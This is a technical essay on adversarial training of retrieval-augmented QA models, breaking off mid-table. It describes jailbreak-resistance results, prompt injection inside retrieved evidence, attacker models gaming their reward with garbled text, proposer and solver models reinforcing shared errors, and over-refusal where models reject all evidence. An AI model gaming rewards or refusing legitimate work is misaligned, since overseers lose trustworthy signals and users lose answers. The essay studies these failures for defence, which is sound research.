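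The judge compares two responses instead of giving each a score, and both models learn from the resulting pairs through DPO. The texts they train on come from copies of the models whose weights are running averages over recent updates. Paulus and colleagues measured how often adversarial prompts still led the defender to behave harmfully, so lower is better. These are their results for Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of such prompts:

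| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam (zero-sum, shared weights) | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Swapped rewards, separate models, numeric scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full method, attacker not trained to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full method, responses judged one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
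| Full method, without averaged copies | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The full method did far better than Self-RedTeam, but the two differ in much more than the attacker's reward. The third row is the closest comparison, since it changes the reward and separates the models but still uses numeric scores and reinforcement learning. The improvement was large on WildJailbreak and small on the other two sets. No experiment reversed only the attacker's reward while keeping the rest of the full method, so the argument about gibberish is plausible but untested in isolation.

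Judging responses in pairs and using averaged copies made more difference than training the attacker. With an attacker that had learned only to produce the right format, harmful behaviour on HarmBench barely changed, though it nearly doubled on WildJailbreak. These results modestly support using a learned attacker and suggest that training details can matter more than which game the models play.

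The gains were less clear for Llama 3.1 8B. The full method cut harmful behaviour on HarmBench from 25.0% to 7.4%, but Llama's rate of helping with harmless requests that looked like attacks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. With Self-RedTeam, that rate was 72.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker that couldn't write enough harmless requests that looked suspicious. So swapped rewards don't guarantee a good balance if the attacker is much better at one half of its task.

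### Whether the argument applies to documents

The worry about rewarding any kind of failure applies to ATM. The attacker earns a reward when the generator gives the gold answer a low probability, and even garbled text can cause this by confusing the generator. But unlike a chatbot, which has to respond to the request the attacker wrote, an answer generator can ignore one bad document and use the others. A passage that only confuses should therefore do little harm when the prompt also contains a clear biography. ATM loses this protection because it scores each fabrication alone. Scoring each one together with the clean list would answer much of the objection without changing the adversarial game.

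Strict opposition also does less damage when answers are short facts. Paulus and colleagues need a judge to decide what counts as a good deflection, and many bad responses are bad in uninteresting ways. For Rankin's occupation, the dataset supplies the right answer, and a generator that learns to give it has learned something useful, whatever kind of mistakes it made before. The kind of mistake still matters to a user, because a refusal prompts another search, while a confident "cook" may go unnoticed. Rewarding the attacker for a chosen false answer takes that difference into account.

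Swapping the attacker's reward criteria requires two types of input that call for opposite responses. ATM has only one, because it always trains its generator to give the gold answer. A designer could add questions for which the search found no supporting document and train the generator to decline them. The attacker would then earn its reward when the generator refuses even though the retrieved documents contain the evidence, or gives a confident false answer when they don't. This would also discourage the generator from handling fabrications by refusing whenever its documents disagree.

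The intent check is the easiest part to adopt. For documents, a judge model would be given the gold answer and the supporting document, and would prevent a fabrication from becoming the preferred one if it is off topic or its claim is true. Unlike a text search for the gold answer, a judge model could recognise "Patois" as another name for the right language, but it would add one model call per document and make some mistakes.

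## How the attacker's text becomes implausible, and what prevents it

ATM can reward the attacker for a passage of scrambled names and contradictory claims as well as for a convincing lie, because either can lower the probability that the generator gives to "Padmé Amidala". If the scrambled passage scores higher, training makes the attacker write more like it. The attacker's documents then become less like anything a search engine would return, and the generator trains on text it will rarely be given in use.

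### When garbled text wins

ATM's main protection is the KL penalty. Under this penalty, the best possible attacker writes a document $d$ with probability proportional to $A_{\mathrm{ref}}(d)\,e^{r(d)/\beta}$. As an illustration, suppose the original Mistral would write one of only three documents for a question. The last three columns show how often the best attacker would write each one.

| Document | Original probability | Reward | Share at β = 4 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 1 |
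|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible fake | 0.60 | 3 | 64% | 63% | 27% |
| Crude denial | 0.39 | 2 | 32% | 25% | 6% |
| Garbled text | 0.01 | 8 | 4% | 13% | 67% |

The original Mistral would write the garbled text once in a hundred tries, but at β = 1 it makes up two thirds of the output. The garbled text earns 5 points more reward than the plausible fake but was 60 times rarer at the start. It becomes more common than the plausible fake when 5 exceeds β × ln 60, or about 4.1β, which happens when β is below about 1.2.

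No value of β gives a good attacker here. At β = 4 garbled text stays rare, but the attacker hardly learns anything, since the plausible fake's share only rises from 60% to 64%. The penalty depends on how improbable a document was for the original Mistral, which is a poor measure of plausibility. A clever lie that Mistral would rarely have written gets the same penalty as equally improbable gibberish.

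ATM only approximates this objective, because it trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring documents. Ranking limits the damage at first. If the attacker writes five documents per question, the garbled text appears for only about 5% of questions, and its score of 8 has no more effect than a score just above the other documents would. But the garbled text ranks highest whenever it appears. Once it makes up 13% of the attacker's output, it appears for half of all questions, so slow drift can speed up from one round to the next.

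The pairs also weaken the penalty. The higher-scoring document is always preferred, so the DPO loss keeps falling as that document's odds rise and never reaches a minimum. In practice, a pair has little further effect once the bracket in the loss reaches about 3. With β = 1, that happens when the odds of the preferred document against the rejected one have grown twentyfold. With β = 0.1, they would have to grow by a factor of about ten trillion, so the length of training would matter more than the penalty. The loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two documents, so both can become less likely at once, and the lost probability can go to text that appears in no pair.

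### The Portman documents, round by round

Zhu and colleagues reproduce one pair of documents from each round for the question about Natalie Portman's character in Star Wars.

| Round | Preferred document | Rejected document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She also played a secret Sith Lord, Mara Jade-Solo | She also played the young Princess Leia |
| 2 | She played Satine Kryze and not Amidala | She will play a new pilot, Sabrina O'Malley |
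| 3 | She played Padmé Naboo, a different person from Padmé Amidicla | She played Dr. Morbius, whom people confuse with Padwet Naboo |

The paper describes the round 1 attacker as lying clumsily by denying the truth, but neither document from that round denies that Portman played Amidala. Both only add a rumour about a second role.

Round 2 is a clear improvement. Satine Kryze is a real character who rules Mandalore in the animated series *The Clone Wars*, but Portman never played her. The preferred document gets the planet right, and its mistake about Portman could appear on a careless fan page. The rejected document is also competent and reads like casting news for a film due out in December 2019.

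In round 3, the preferred document renames Portman's character Padmé Naboo and warns readers not to confuse her with a senator called Padmé Amidicla. It says Pernilla August played the senator, but she really played Anakin Skywalker's mother. In the rejected document, which is nearly incoherent, Padwet Naboo marries Anakin and dies, her mother runs for office in her name, and the actor who played her is a droid called Padwet Decoy.

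Zhu and colleagues take the invented names as a sign that the attacker is getting stronger, because each looks like a possible answer. Someone who half remembers a queen from the planet Naboo might say "Padmé Naboo". But "Amidicla" and "Padwet" appear in no film, and it's hard to imagine a web page using them, so they look more like drift. Zhu and colleagues also point to the generator's rising loss, but garbled text would raise that loss too.

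A flaw in the score could also explain the corrupted names, because the generator predicts each token of the gold answer with the earlier ones already supplied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Padmé Amidala" has three tokens, "Padmé", "Amid" and "ala". With the Satine document, the generator gives "Padmé" a probability of only 0.05. Once that token is supplied, it can recall the other two from memory, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95, so the perplexity is 2.9. The third-round document leaves "Padmé" at 0.9 but makes "Naboo" the likely next word and "icla" the likely ending, so "Amid" and "ala" get 0.1 and 0.2, and the perplexity is 3.8. A misspelled near-copy can therefore score higher than a coherent rival name, even though a human reader would find the rival name more misleading.

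The randomness of the attacker's sampling probably isn't the cause, since Zhu and colleagues report a single setting for it and the first-round documents are fluent. The muddled Padwet document was also the rejected one, so the update in that round pushed the attacker away from it. Six documents for one question are too few to be confident, but the most likely explanation is a stronger attack in round 2 and some exploitation of the score in round 3. Researchers could settle this fairly simply by giving each round's documents to a language model that took no part in the training and counting its wrong answers, since a good lie should mislead that model too.

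### Holding the attacker to its starting point

ATM uses the original Mistral as the reference for every round's attacker. Using the previous round's attacker instead would allow further improvement, but would also let drift accumulate. If the rewards stayed the same, the exponents would add up, and after $k$ rounds the best attacker would be proportional to $A_{\mathrm{ref}}(d)\,e^{k\,r(d)/\beta}$. In the three-document example with β = 2, the garbled text would have a 13% share after one round, 67% after two and 96% after three. These figures are only illustrative, because real rewards would change as the generator trained.

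A fixed reference adds little overhead, only a frozen 7-billion-parameter model in memory and one extra pass over each document in a pair. It also reduces cycling between old and new attacks. Its main drawback is that it weakens the attacker. As the generator improves, the lies that still work may be ones the original Mistral would almost never write, and the penalty discourages those as strongly as nonsense.

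Capping the reward would help more in the three-document example. If no document could earn more than 4 points, the garbled text's share at β = 1 would fall from 67% to about 4%, and the plausible fake's share would rise to 78%. In ATM, which uses only the ranking, a cap would produce ties. The program could break them by choosing the document to which the original Mistral assigns the highest probability, a number the program already computes for DPO. Someone has to choose the cap, though, and the attacker would earn no more reward for improving on documents that already reach it.

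### Checking whether the text is plausible

The plausibility check that takes the least compute is measuring the fabricated document's perplexity. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) tested this as a defence against planted documents, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compute perplexity. Clean documents from Natural Questions had an average perplexity of 143. One attack, HotFlip, uses the retriever's gradients to find tokens that make a document rank higher, and the resulting strings often look like noise. Documents altered this way scored 5,726 when they targeted one retriever and 113 when they targeted another. Fluent fabrications from a trained attacker scored 74, lower than the clean documents.

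Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor defence because fluent fabrications get through. That is an advantage when training an attacker, since the filter should reject noise but let fluent lies through. The filter's weakness is that perplexity averages over the whole text. If three tokens in a 150-token passage each add 8 to the total log loss, perplexity rises by only 17%. "Amidicla" would pass, and so would most of the Padwet story, since its sentences are grammatical even though its plot makes no sense.

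A language model acting as judge could catch the plot by rating how credible the document seems, much as Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the evidence for false claims. A document with a low rating could not become the preferred half of a pair. Judging all 1.5 million fabrications in the earlier cost example would take one call each. Judging only the top-scoring document for each question, and moving down the ranking when one fails, would take little more than 300,000 calls if most passed. But the rejected and unjudged documents would still go into the attacked list, so the generator would train on some implausible text.

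A judge can also be too strict. Real pages that make false claims are often sloppy, with misspelled names and stories that contradict themselves, and the generator should train on some of them. So it seems better for the judge to reject only documents that even a careless person wouldn't write, and to keep crude denials.

### Copied questions and repeated tricks

An attacker can also find a trick that scores well and use it everywhere. AdvRAGgen, the attacker trained by Pathmanathan and colleagues, shows how this happens. It receives a question and a harmful document and rewrites the document so that the retriever will return it for that question. One of its rewards is the retriever's measure of similarity between the rewritten document and the question. The easiest way to raise this similarity is to repeat the question, and pasting the question into a document is already a known attack.

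Two more signals counter this. One is the similarity between the rewritten document and the original, which keeps the harmful content in place. The other is a penalty for overlap with the question, based on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. A passage that contains the whole question "What character did Natalie Portman play in Star Wars?" would incur a large penalty, and one about "the actress's part in the prequels" a small one. The attacker trains on the combined signals with DPO.

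Both measures take very little computation, but similarity is a limited test of a document. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a passage that answers a question about the capital of France with "Berlin". The passage is fluent and close to the question, and a retriever cannot detect that it is false. Rewarding similarity to an original document also requires someone to supply the original, and the attacker can only rephrase the lie in it. The copying penalty has a drawback too. Genuine pages often use a question as a heading, and if the fabrications in training never do, the generator could learn to treat such headings as a sign that a page is genuine.

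ATM's attacker has less reason to copy the question, since its documents don't have to pass a retriever. Repetition is a more likely problem. The two first-round Portman documents are titled "Natalie Portman's Unknown Role in Star Wars" and "Natalie Portman's Unknown Star Wars Character". ATM scores each document alone, so five versions of one rumour can score as high as five different lies. The program could drop near-duplicate fabrications for the same question, but the attacker could still use one rumour format for every actor.

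Penalties for a particular habit can work once developers have noticed it. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to write search questions and to answer them. Opening documents helped the model early on, so training reinforced the habit until the model was reopening pages it had already read. The penalty starts at 1.5 opened documents per search and reaches its maximum at 2.5, where it takes 0.5 off a reward of at most 1. Because it depends on this ratio, it avoids discouraging tasks that need many documents. A similar penalty for the phrase "shocking discovery" would be easy to write, but the attacker could switch to another phrase, which developers would also have to notice.

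### True fabrications and unanswerable questions

Some of the documents the attacker fabricates are true. ATM's Wikipedia copy dates from December 2018, when the gold answer to a question about the British monarch was Elizabeth II. The attacker, Mistral, came out in 2023, so its document might name Charles III. That document would earn a high reward, and the generator would be trained to reject it even though it is correct and more recent. A judge with access to current search results could catch this, but each call would cost more. Dropping questions whose answers change over time is cheaper, but it removes the cases in which documents matter most.

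The opposite problem occurs when the search finds no supporting document for a question. The ATM algorithm, as printed, still includes these questions, so the generator trains to give the gold answer from a list that contains only irrelevant and false documents. It can lower its loss only by relying on memory, and it gets no practice at finding the truth among the documents.

The system in *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had a more severe version of this problem. A proposer receives a true answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question. A solver, which is the same model with another prompt, then makes several attempts to find the answer by searching. The proposer's reward is the share of attempts that fail, so it could get the maximum by writing questions that have no answer or whose correct answer differs from the one it was given.

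To address this, Lu and colleagues collect everything the proposer found during its search and have the solver answer from those documents alone. If the solver doesn't reach the expected answer, the program discards the question. They add unrelated documents to make this test more like real retrieval. Before the test, simple rules remove questions that are empty, are very short, were written without a search, or contain the answer. They found that rewarding the proposer for passing the test made training inefficient, so they use the test only to filter questions.

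Tan and colleagues go further. Their verifier is a frozen copy of the initial model, so it can't drift along with the model being trained. It rejects a question if the documents don't support the expected answer, or if it can answer the question without searching. The solver makes eight attempts at each question that passes. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the proposer's reward is only 0.2 out of 1. With these filters, the weight on the KL penalty is only 0.001. This weight can't be compared with the β in the three-document example, because the rewards have a different scale and the penalty is an average over tokens.

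The checks use a lot of computation. For each starting document, the proposer makes eight attempts to write a question, and the solver may make 64 attempts to answer them. The model trains on only sixteen of these 72 attempts. Accuracy on six search benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 51.3% to 62.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version, which suggests the computation was worthwhile. But these gains come from the whole system, including its new way of building questions, so they are weak evidence for the value of the filters alone.

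An answerability check would take far less compute in ATM, because the question and the retrieved list never change, so the program would have to check each question only once, before the first round. A frozen copy of the generator would answer from the clean list, and the program would drop the questions it got wrong. This would also remove questions that the generator could have learned to answer, which are some of the hardest ones. Searching the retrieved documents for the gold answer instead would keep more of those, but it would miss paraphrases. SearchMaster's rule against questions that the model can answer from memory would not suit ATM, because ATM's generator needs practice on documents that contradict what it knows.

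### Two models that agree on mistakes

Filters help only if the model applying them can recognise the mistakes. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) audited Dr. Zero, a system that trains a proposer to write questions and expected answers from source documents, and trains a solver on them. The proposer's reward is highest when only one of the solver's five answers matches the expected one, and zero when all or none do.

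Suppose the proposer misreads a biography and records George Rankin's birth year as 1878, which is nine years too early. The solver trains on that answer. In the next round the proposer asks how old Rankin was when he entered parliament, and its expected answer is nine years too high. The solver makes the same mistake, so the system counts the match as a success. Chen and colleagues call this co-cheating, and stress that the term doesn't imply any intent to cooperate.

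After training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the saved answers against the source documents to measure false agreement, the share of comparisons in which the solver's answer matched an expected answer that was wrong. This share rose from 0.4% in round 1 to 6.1% in round 3 with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% with a 9-billion-parameter one. By round 3, the larger solver matched the expected answer 75.2% of the time but was correct only 68.9% of the time, so the training signal overstated its progress.

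One attempted remedy is multi-sample verification, in which the model answers each new question three times with the source document and three times without it, and the question stays only if the majority answer is the same in both cases. The other, CrossFit, divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver then scores questions from the group it didn't train on, so it can't repeat a mistake it learned from the same source. The main solver still trains on both groups. The table shows the results after three rounds, with accuracy averaged over seven question sets.

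| Training | False agreement, 4B / 9B | Accuracy, 4B / 9B | GPU-hours, 4B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% / 8.8% | 40.0% / 42.8% | 379 / 476 |
| With multi-sample verification | 5.7% / 7.2% | 40.7% / 43.6% | 719 / 903 |
| With CrossFit | 3.0% / 3.7% | 48.8% / 51.2% | 650 / 854 |
| With both | 2.0% / 1.7% | 49.1% / 51.5% | 990 / 1,281 |

Verification nearly doubled the compute and achieved little, probably because the six answers come from the same model and share its mistakes. CrossFit used slightly less compute and accounted for almost all of the gain in accuracy. The audit left about 14% of comparisons unjudged and relied on another language model as its judge, though a much stronger one.

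CrossFit also changes which questions the proposer writes later, so Chen and colleagues repeated the scoring on a fixed set of 3,000 questions. False agreement fell from 5.8% to 0.4% for the smaller model and from 7.3% to 0.1% for the larger. In a separate comparison, using an extra solver that had trained on the same sources gave false agreement rates of 6.4% and 8.7%, no better than the original system. A separate scorer therefore helped only when it had trained on different sources.

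ATM avoids this form of co-cheating because its gold answers come from public datasets and the attacker can't change them. A version that wrote its own questions would be exposed to it. However, ATM's generator scores fabrications on questions it has trained on, since the printed algorithm goes through the same list in every round. By round 3 it may have memorised "Padmé Amidala" as the answer to the Portman question. Well-written lies would then have little effect on the generator's score, and misspelled names and scrambled plots would be the best way to raise it.

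Scoring each question with a generator that trained on other questions would remove that pressure towards nonsense, but it would require two extra generators. In CrossFit, the extra solvers added 72% to the GPU-hours for the smaller model and 79% for the larger. Halving the extra solvers' training reduced these increases to 36% and 40%, with almost the same false agreement on the fixed questions.

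## How the answer generator learns to resist without ignoring its documents

ATM trains its generator with a loss called MITO, short for Multi-agent Iterative Tuning Optimization. It adds a KL penalty to the ordinary supervised loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MITO}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T_a}\log P_G(a_t\mid a_{<t};q,D')+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T_a}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_G(\cdot\mid a_{<t};q,D)\,\|\,P_G(\cdot\mid a_{<t};q,D')\big]$$

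The supervised part measures how improbable the gold answer is when the attacked list $D'$ is in the prompt. The KL part measures how much the generator's predictions with the attacked list differ from its predictions with the clean list $D$. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2 by default. Only the answer tokens count. The attacked list is longer than the clean one, so the program pads the shorter prompt on the left to align the answer tokens.

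### One token, and a gap in the published method

Suppose the next token of the gold answer is "Padmé", and the generator gives it a probability of 0.9 with the clean list and 0.6 with the attacked list. The supervised part is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. If all other tokens are grouped into one, the KL part is $0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4}$, or 0.23. At $\alpha=0.2$ the total is 0.56, over 90% of it from the supervised part.

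The KL part still matters because it changes the generator's training target. If the clean probability $p$ is a fixed number, the two parts together train the attacked answer towards a blend in which the gold token gets a probability of $(1+\alpha p)/(1+\alpha)$. With $p=0.9$ that target is 0.98, which is close to certainty. But if the generator gives the gold token only 0.05 with the clean list, the target drops to 0.84. The generator is therefore under less pressure to produce answers that even the clean documents didn't lead it to, which it could only memorise.

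However, the KL part also falls if the clean answer gets worse. Lowering the clean probability from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the KL part to 0.09 and the total to 0.53. Raising the attacked probability from 0.6 to 0.7 would cut the total more, to 0.38, but nothing in the loss directly opposes lowering the clean probability. Developers can prevent this by stopping the gradient through the clean probabilities, which treats them as constants during the update. Zhu and colleagues don't state whether they did this, so anyone rebuilding ATM should check their released code before copying the value of $\alpha$.

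TRADES, an older method for image classifiers, puts its supervised term on the clean input instead. *SORA* (2026) describes its loss as the error on the clean image plus a weighted KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and altered images. With the probabilities above and a weight of 0.2, lowering the clean probability to 0.8 would raise the TRADES loss from 0.15 to 0.24. The loss discourages this change only when the weight is small. At the weight of 6 that TRADES uses for one standard image set, the same change would lower the loss from 1.46 to 0.77, because the weighted KL term would fall by more than the clean error would rise.

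A version of MITO with a supervised term on both lists and a stopped gradient would be safer than the published version. It would need little extra compute because the generator already processes the clean list to compute the KL term.

### What happens when α is too large

Zhu and colleagues trained ATM with four values of $\alpha$. The table shows subspan match on Natural Questions, with five retrieved and five fabricated documents in each prompt. The generator scored 49.7% at round 0.

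| α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.7% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| 0.1 | 54.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| 0.2 | 53.1% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 47.1% | 44.4% |

Three rounds of training gained about 3 points without the KL term and roughly twice that with a small one. The KL term helped much less on TriviaQA, where the best score was 68.8% without it and 69.4% with it, and on WebQuestions, where the best scores were 47.3% and 48.9%. Zhu and colleagues don't estimate how much the scores would vary between training runs. Without the KL term ($\alpha=0$), scores move by a point or two from round to round, so we can't tell from the table whether $\alpha=0.1$ or $\alpha=0.2$ is better.

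The fall at 0.5 is too large and too steady to be noise. By round 3 the generator was 5 points worse than before any adversarial training. This would be hard to explain if the clean probabilities had been constants. The blended target for the gold token would then never be lower than 1/1.5, or two thirds, so the gold answer would remain the main target and the scores should level off.

A gradient that also reaches the clean answer fits the pattern better. The loss then rewards the generator for making its two answers alike by any means, including ignoring the documents. A generator that ignored them would give the same answer with both lists, so its KL part would be exactly zero, but it would lose the benefit of retrieval. The fall is therefore mild evidence that Zhu and colleagues didn't stop the gradient. It could also come from unstable training at that weight, which is their interpretation.

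Testing the 0.5 generator with clean lists and with no documents would help show whether it learned to ignore its documents. If the two scores converged over the rounds, the generator had stopped using its documents. The published sweep covers only lists that contain fabrications.

### Three ways to lower the loss

A generator can reach a low MITO loss on the Portman question by finding the cast list among the fabricated documents and copying the name from it. Retrieval depends on this skill because the skill also works for a film that came out last week.

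The generator can also recall "Padmé Amidala" from its weights and ignore the documents. ATM makes this fairly easy because its warm-up includes answering questions without documents, and each round appears to use the same questions. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on many answers a model already knows strengthens its reliance on memory, and that the model then tends to overlook the evidence in its prompt. To counter this, the paper trains the model on passages that contradict what it knows.

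The third way is a shortcut: the generator learns to discount any passage that sounds like the attacker's. Training the attacker makes this harder because its style changes, but the penalty in DPO keeps it close to its starting point, so parts of that style may last. The shortcut would also lead the generator to discount true pages that sound similar, such as one with a sensational headline.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) treats recall from memory as useful and trains it deliberately, with a reinforcement-learning method called Knowledgeable-R1. The model writes answers with and without the retrieved documents, and comparing them teaches it when to trust its memory. The paper reports a 22.89% gain over the best earlier methods when the documents contradicted the facts, and no loss when they were fully accurate.

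Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) take the opposite view in *Faithfulness-QA*. They took passages from two question sets and replaced the name that answers each question with another of the same type, producing 99,094 examples for training models to follow the passage over their memory. These altered passages closely resemble ATM's fabrications, but the two methods train opposite responses to them. In ATM, the search has usually also returned a document with the true answer, so the generator can compare the false passage with it. When there is no other document to compare, the right response depends on whether a mistaken document or an outdated memory is more likely, and neither kind of training can settle that in general. For a system meant to supply facts the model lacks, it seems acceptable to use recall to choose between conflicting documents, but recall is a bad substitute for reading them.

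### Tests that tell the three apart

A high score on an attacked list is compatible with all three behaviours, but changes to the documents affect them differently.

| Change to the test | Generator that reads | Generator that recalls | Generator that spots style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all names and facts with invented ones, consistently | Accuracy holds | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy holds |
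| Remove the supporting document | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy holds | Accuracy collapses |
| Rewrite the true document in the attacker's style, and the false ones in an encyclopedia's | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy collapses |
| Use fabrications from a different writer | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |

The drops would rarely be complete, since a real generator will mix the three, but the size of each drop gives a rough idea of the mixture. Zhu and colleagues ran the test with other writers but not the other three tests.

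In the test with invented names, accuracy could also drop because the invented questions are harder or their passages are worded differently. *MemoReason* (2026) avoids this by filling the same annotated templates with real and invented entities, which keeps the document structure and the logic of the question the same. Any gap in accuracy between the two versions is then due to the model's familiarity with the names.

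Another way to rule out recall is to choose questions the model can't answer without evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), five models received passages that didn't contain the answer, and only one of their 180 responses was correct. A passage that settled the question raised accuracy by an average of 93 points across the four main models. The test was small, with 18 questions per model in each condition, but a gain on such questions is very unlikely to come from memory.

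*RAG-Stress* (2026), by contrast, uses only questions the model answers correctly without retrieval. It counts how often a false passage makes the model switch to one designated wrong answer, with clean evidence as a separate control. On this measure, an ATM generator that ignored its documents would score as perfectly resistant. Developers therefore need to test the generator both on questions it can answer from memory and on questions it can't.

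### When the generator distrusts everything

Training against false documents can also make a model reject true ones. Sun, Chow and colleagues measured this in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), using 1,000 questions in four versions each: with no added context, with a hint towards a wrong answer, with a hint towards the right one, and with an irrelevant passage. The hints took forms such as forum replies, search snippets and answer keys. Misleading hints affected even the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

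Sun and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. Their method, SCOPE, uses DPO. The preferred response is a correct one from the model itself, usually its answer without a hint, and the rejected response is the wrong one it gave when misled. Each pair appears with all four versions of the question, in equal shares. One comparison method used DPO on the misleading version only. Another used supervised fine-tuning on the correct responses with all four versions, without the rejected responses. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training.

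| Model and training | No context | Misleading hint | Correct hint | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% |
| Supervised, all four versions | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% | 68.7% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 92.6% |
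| DPO on misleading hints only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| Supervised, all four versions | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 92.8% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 94.3% |

After training on misleading hints only, Llama did 14.5 points worse with a correct hint than with none. A test with only clean questions and misleading hints would have missed this, because scores on both went up. Qwen's losses were only about 3 points, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

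ATM's generator is partly protected from learning to ignore its documents, because the attacked list still contains the retrieved documents and the answer is often in one of them. Rejecting everything would therefore raise its loss on questions it can't answer from memory. But every supervised example in the adversarial rounds includes fabrications, so the generator is trained on clean lists only through the KL part. The obvious remedy is to add supervised examples with clean lists to each batch. Paulus and colleagues include harmless requests for the same reason when they train a chatbot to resist disguised harmful ones.

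But balanced examples may not be enough. The supervised models above trained on the same mixture as SCOPE, and Llama still lost 5 points when given correct hints. Supervised training shows the model a good answer but not which mistake to avoid. ATM could show it those mistakes with little extra work. When a fabrication leads the generator to answer "Satine Kryze", for example, that response could become the rejected answer in a preference pair.

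Sun and colleagues also wrote each correct hint in the same style as the misleading one, with a similar source and level of confidence, so a model can't pass the test by judging tone alone. ATM's training could use the same idea if the attacker also wrote some true passages from the gold answer. The phrase "shocking discovery" would then appear above both true and false claims, so discounting it wouldn't help the generator. Writing the extra passages would take more compute, and the attacker's writing already takes most of it.

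These results come from one training run per method on two small models, and most of the questions test knowledge and reasoning that the models may already have. They are stronger evidence that over-correction is a danger than of how large it would be for a generator reading ten documents.

### Rewarding the use of correct evidence

The generator can also over-correct by refusing to answer. MITO doesn't encourage refusals, because every example ends in a gold answer. But reinforcement learning can, because a refusal may score better than a wrong answer.

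Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, tried to train a model to use the good evidence in a contaminated search result and ignore the rest. In a pilot with unsafe text mixed into the results, Qwen3.5 4B rejected everything in 55% of cases, accepted everything in 15% and selected properly in 30%. The 9B version rejected everything in 70% of cases. Both versions handled outdated or badly formatted text perfectly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models reject everything when the text is unsafe because safety training teaches them to refuse harmful requests.

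SelectBench is a training set of 1,300 questions that each require several facts. Each question comes with real evidence mixed with bad text, such as a wrong summary, a similar but wrong name, an encouragement to refuse, or an instruction aimed at the model (a prompt injection). The reward is +1 for a correct and complete answer that adopts none of the bad text, −1 for adopting any of it or for not using the search tool, and 0 for anything else, including an unnecessary refusal. A length penalty starts at 768 tokens and reaches −1 at 1,024, which cancels the reward for a correct answer. One version of the training applied these rules by matching phrases, and the other used a language model as judge.

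| Result on 325 test questions | Original Qwen3.5 4B | Phrase rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no forbidden text adopted | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Correct and complete answer | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Adopted forbidden text | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Followed an injected instruction | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Refused unnecessarily | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The gains in the top row are 10 questions out of 325 for the phrase rules and 13 for the judge. The model trained with a judge improved on 21 questions and got worse on 8, which on its own gives a p-value of 0.024. But Chen and colleagues had planned nine comparisons, which makes a small p-value more likely to come up by luck. After the Holm correction for this, the p-values were 0.691 for the phrase rules and 0.217 for the judge. They describe the result as a modest directional improvement, not a conclusive one.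 They also trained each version only once.

The phrase-matching scorer probably makes the models look worse than they are. It searches the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer, for forbidden phrases. A phrase doesn't count if a word like "not" appears within the four tokens before it or a word like "false" follows closely. So a model that quotes a false claim and rejects it two sentences later would still count as having adopted it. This may explain part of the gap between the 85% of answers that were correct and the 22% that passed the full test.

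There was no sign of over-correction. With clean documents, exact match on 7,080 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one document, was 60.03% both before and after training with the judge. This is limited reassurance, because the training changed the model so little that it was unlikely to do harm.

In a longer run, the reward could teach the model to refuse. With the original model's test scores, an attempt to answer earns about 0.22 − 0.73, or −0.5 on average, while a refusal earns 0. The model didn't drift towards refusing, perhaps because it refused so rarely. Training compares attempts in groups of eight, and if 1% of attempts are refusals, only about 8% of groups contain one. Once refusals became common enough to appear regularly, training would favour them. A penalty of more than 0.5 for refusing when the documents contain the answer would remove that incentive,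 and the penalty could shrink as the model got better at answering.

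## Why the two models can go round in circles

If the generator stops resisting old fabrications as it adapts to new ones, the attacker can go back to the old ones. Each model would then improve in every round against the latest version of the other, but neither would get better overall.

### A game with two styles

Suppose the attacker can write fabricated documents in only two styles, either detailed, with many names and dates, or plain, with a false claim made in a sentence or two. The generator protects itself by distrusting one style. It can't distrust both, because it would then have no documents to use. A fabricated document succeeds when it is written in the style the generator trusts.

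| | Generator distrusts detailed documents | Generator distrusts plain documents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes detailed documents | Fails | Succeeds |
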